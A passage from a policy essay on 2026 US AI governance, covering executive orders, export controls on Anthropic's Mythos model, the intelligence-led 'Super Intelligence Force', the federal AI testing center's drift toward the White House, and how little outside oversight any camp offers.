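- Nothing in the section on new models authorizes a mandatory license, and nobody can go to court to enforce any part of the order.

The June order was weaker than the May draft, if The Next Web described that draft accurately. The order had no reporting requirement and no mandate for Commerce's center. Sacks's allies kept the system voluntary, and the NSA gained the power to decide which models the system covered. The order gives Congress no role.

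Trump also signed a memorandum that month telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Under *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting Americans' civil liberties when they use AI, even though their own conduct may need checking.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing system, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. The controls barred foreigners from using its Mythos model, including some of the people who had built it. Anthropic took down Mythos and Fable, a related model for general use, until July 1. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* concluded that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing system that could spread to other developers.

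Commerce defended voluntary cooperation in May but took two products off the market by letter in June, which makes it difficult to see the department as the government's liberal wing. Lutnick's decision may have been justified, since Amazon had warned Bessent about safety problems at Anthropic. But it gave one cabinet secretary more control over a company's models without giving outsiders a new way to question how he used it.

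In early August, officials told AI executives that the government would review new models to check that they couldn't help anyone make biological weapons or break into classified systems. The review exempted open models, whose code anyone can modify. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the framework by September but not published it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

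Curi also described a contest for influence between Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios. A White House spokesperson called this account "fake news". Officials were still debating an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks opposed the idea. Meanwhile, the United States was urging other countries not to create their own AI regulators.

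Congress also made little progress. Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a Senate bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. But *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) pointed out that any serious bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Trump had just blamed "negative forces" for warning about things he said would not happen. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted the president, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet before Congress wrote any rules.

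### An intelligence chief takes charge

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also joined. The group answers to Trump and Wiles.

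The force has 120 days to do its work, so its recommendations should be ready around the start of February 2027. Trump promised that it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. These groups may be heard, but none is a member of the force. Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that he would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

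Clayton's appointment could be a victory for the officials who wanted intelligence agencies to test models. He oversees those agencies, and the June order had already given the NSA an important decision. If they tested models, outsiders would find it harder to learn how a model performed or why officials approved it, because intelligence work is secret by default.

But Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), and is not a career spy. Kupor's preferred approach sounds more like financial regulation than espionage. He wants outside auditors to report to companies' boards, and thinks securities law would then put serious pressure on the companies. Investors could perhaps sue a company that misled them about its models' safety. However, securities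 law mainly punishes deception, so it would not stop a company from taking a risk it had honestly disclosed.

Past transitions also suggest that Clayton's job is a weak guide to whether he would share power. Brazil's security services resisted a political opening, while the head of Poland's secret police helped negotiate one. A better guide will be whether Clayton's group recommends letting anyone outside the executive branch see the test results or challenge a decision.

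### The testing center moves closer to the White House

The director of Commerce's testing center lost his job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

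In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that the White House attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the center six months earlier. If so, the move was not simply a White House takeover that Commerce resisted.

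On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the government had asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen if the center gets money to run more tests but isn't free to publish the results.

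An informal reporting line is also hard for outsiders to monitor. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department, so a member of Congress who asks who approved or delayed a report may get an incomplete answer.

### Restricting access without accepting oversight

The press placed Emil Michael in two apparently opposite camps. In May, Politico's sources said he was pushing for tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, in opposition to Sacks. In October, Curi grouped him with Sacks as wary of slowing development or of new rules that might reduce competition.

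He may have changed his mind, or one set of sources may have described him inaccurately, but he could also hold both positions at once. The officials who spoke in May said Hegseth and Michael wanted to keep dangerous models out of China's hands. Someone with that aim can also want American companies to build such models as fast as possible. Michael had also negotiated with Amodei over the limits on Claude, which the Pentagon wanted removed. All three positions fit a wish for powerful models that the US military can use freely and China can't use at all.

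Restricting access limits who can use a model, while independent oversight lets somebody check the people who decide, and perhaps overrule them. Suppose a new model can shut down power grids, and the government allows only 40 organizations to use it. That might prevent a disaster. But if the Pentagon is one of the 40 and the list is secret, the public can't learn how the Pentagon uses the model, or object if the Pentagon uses it against Americans. An oversight rule might require a judge's approval for certain uses, or give a congressional committee the test results and a record of who has access.

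A government can have rules that restrict access to AI without rules that provide oversight, and vice versa. June's export controls restricted access with very little oversight. A law that let companies release anything but made them publish every test result would do roughly the opposite. Reports that call an official a "hawk" or "cautious" usually concern restrictions on access, so they don't show whether the official would share power.

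### What each camp would give outsiders

The table is a rough map, because officials moved between camps and most of the evidence about their aims is anonymous.

| Camp | What it reportedly wanted | What say outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon leaders, including Hegseth and Michael | Models without suppliers' limits, kept away from China, and no slowdown | None beyond existing law |
| Supporters of testing by intelligence agencies | Security agencies evaluate dangerous models before release | Very little for the public or other countries. Congress's intelligence committees could ask questions in private. |
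| Commerce Department | Civilian testing by agreement with companies | The center could inform outsiders by publishing its results, but it has stopped doing so. |
| Wiles and Bessent | An early look at new models for the government | No reported plan to include anyone else |
| Sacks and his allies | No new regulator, and a federal override of state AI laws | Courts could still apply existing laws, but states would lose power. |

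Other countries fare badly in every row of the table. Lutnick discussed wider access to advanced models with the G7, a group of rich democracies, and Britain's government has been able to use Mythos. But access to an American model doesn't give a country a say in whether an American company builds it.

### Softliners, or rivals for the same power?

Commerce's testing staff come closest to being softliners. Published results allow outsiders to criticize the government as well as the companies, and a civilian center has fewer reasons for secrecy than the NSA. If the law had guaranteed the center's right to publish, outsiders would have gained a procedural right. But publishing was only a habit, and the center stopped doing it.

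The Commerce Department's leaders behaved more like rivals for control. None of the reports describes them asking Congress to give the center legal independence or proposing that outsiders vote on its decisions. Lutnick invited White House officials to help run the center and used export controls on his own authority. If Commerce had won the contest in May, a different part of the executive branch would have tested the models, but the president would still have had final authority.

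Przeworski's sign of a cracking regime, an appeal to excluded groups, is also mostly missing. The officials' allies were AI companies, which were hardly excluded. Sacks passed on the industry's concerns, Cairncross's office consulted the largest developers, and Commerce defended its good relations with them. The former officials who talked to the Associated Press are a partial exception, because they told the public about an arrangement the government had not announced, but they had already left their jobs.

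Rivalry between agencies can still benefit outsiders. Two agencies that test the same model might catch each other's mistakes, and officials who lose an argument have a reason to tell a reporter or a senator about it. Putting everyone under one task force could end both benefits. But the rivalry also left the government without a testing framework for weeks after Mythos appeared, and a quicker decision by one agency might have been safer.

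Trump's officials can reasonably object to letting an unelected test director overrule an elected president. But even an interested voter would struggle to judge how well the system works and hold the president to account for it, because the NSA's tests are classified, the review framework is unpublished and Commerce's reports have stopped.

An act of Congress could change this by requiring the government to publish test results or giving an independent agency the power to halt a release. None of the camps is known to have pushed for either. Kupor argued against rigid legislation because AI changes so quickly that a law might soon be out of date. That concern is fair for detailed technical limits but less convincing for a law about who sees the results and who can appeal, since neither depends much on how the latest model works.

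### How much can outsiders see of China's divisions?

The New York Times reported in August that some Chinese officials had privately been discussing a form of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown University professor and former White House official, said China's government seemed more interested in talking about AI than nuclear weapons or missile defense. He thought it saw "a gap in capability" that might favor the United States.

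None of this shows that China's leaders are split. A united government that believed it was behind might also want limits on its rival. Even if some officials want an agreement and others do not, they might disagree only about how to deal with Washington and still agree that the Communist Party should keep control of AI inside China.

The lack of visible factions in China is not evidence of unity either. Disputes in Washington are visible because officials talk to reporters, companies sue and courts publish what they learn. In China the party controls the press and the courts, and officials who lose an argument have strong reasons to keep quiet, as Zhao Ziyang's secretly recorded tapes show. Counting reported splits in the two countries would mostly measure how freely people can report them.

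This makes cooperation harder. Some Trump administration officials answered the July call to slow down by asking, "What about China?" A Chinese official who favored restraint could not easily reassure them, because they could not tell whether he spoke for a faction or the whole leadership, or was only bargaining. The opposition in Crescenzi's model likewise must guess who controls the regime. An agreement that let each side inspect the other's largest data centers would reduce this guesswork, because inspectors can see what a government does without knowing which faction decided it.
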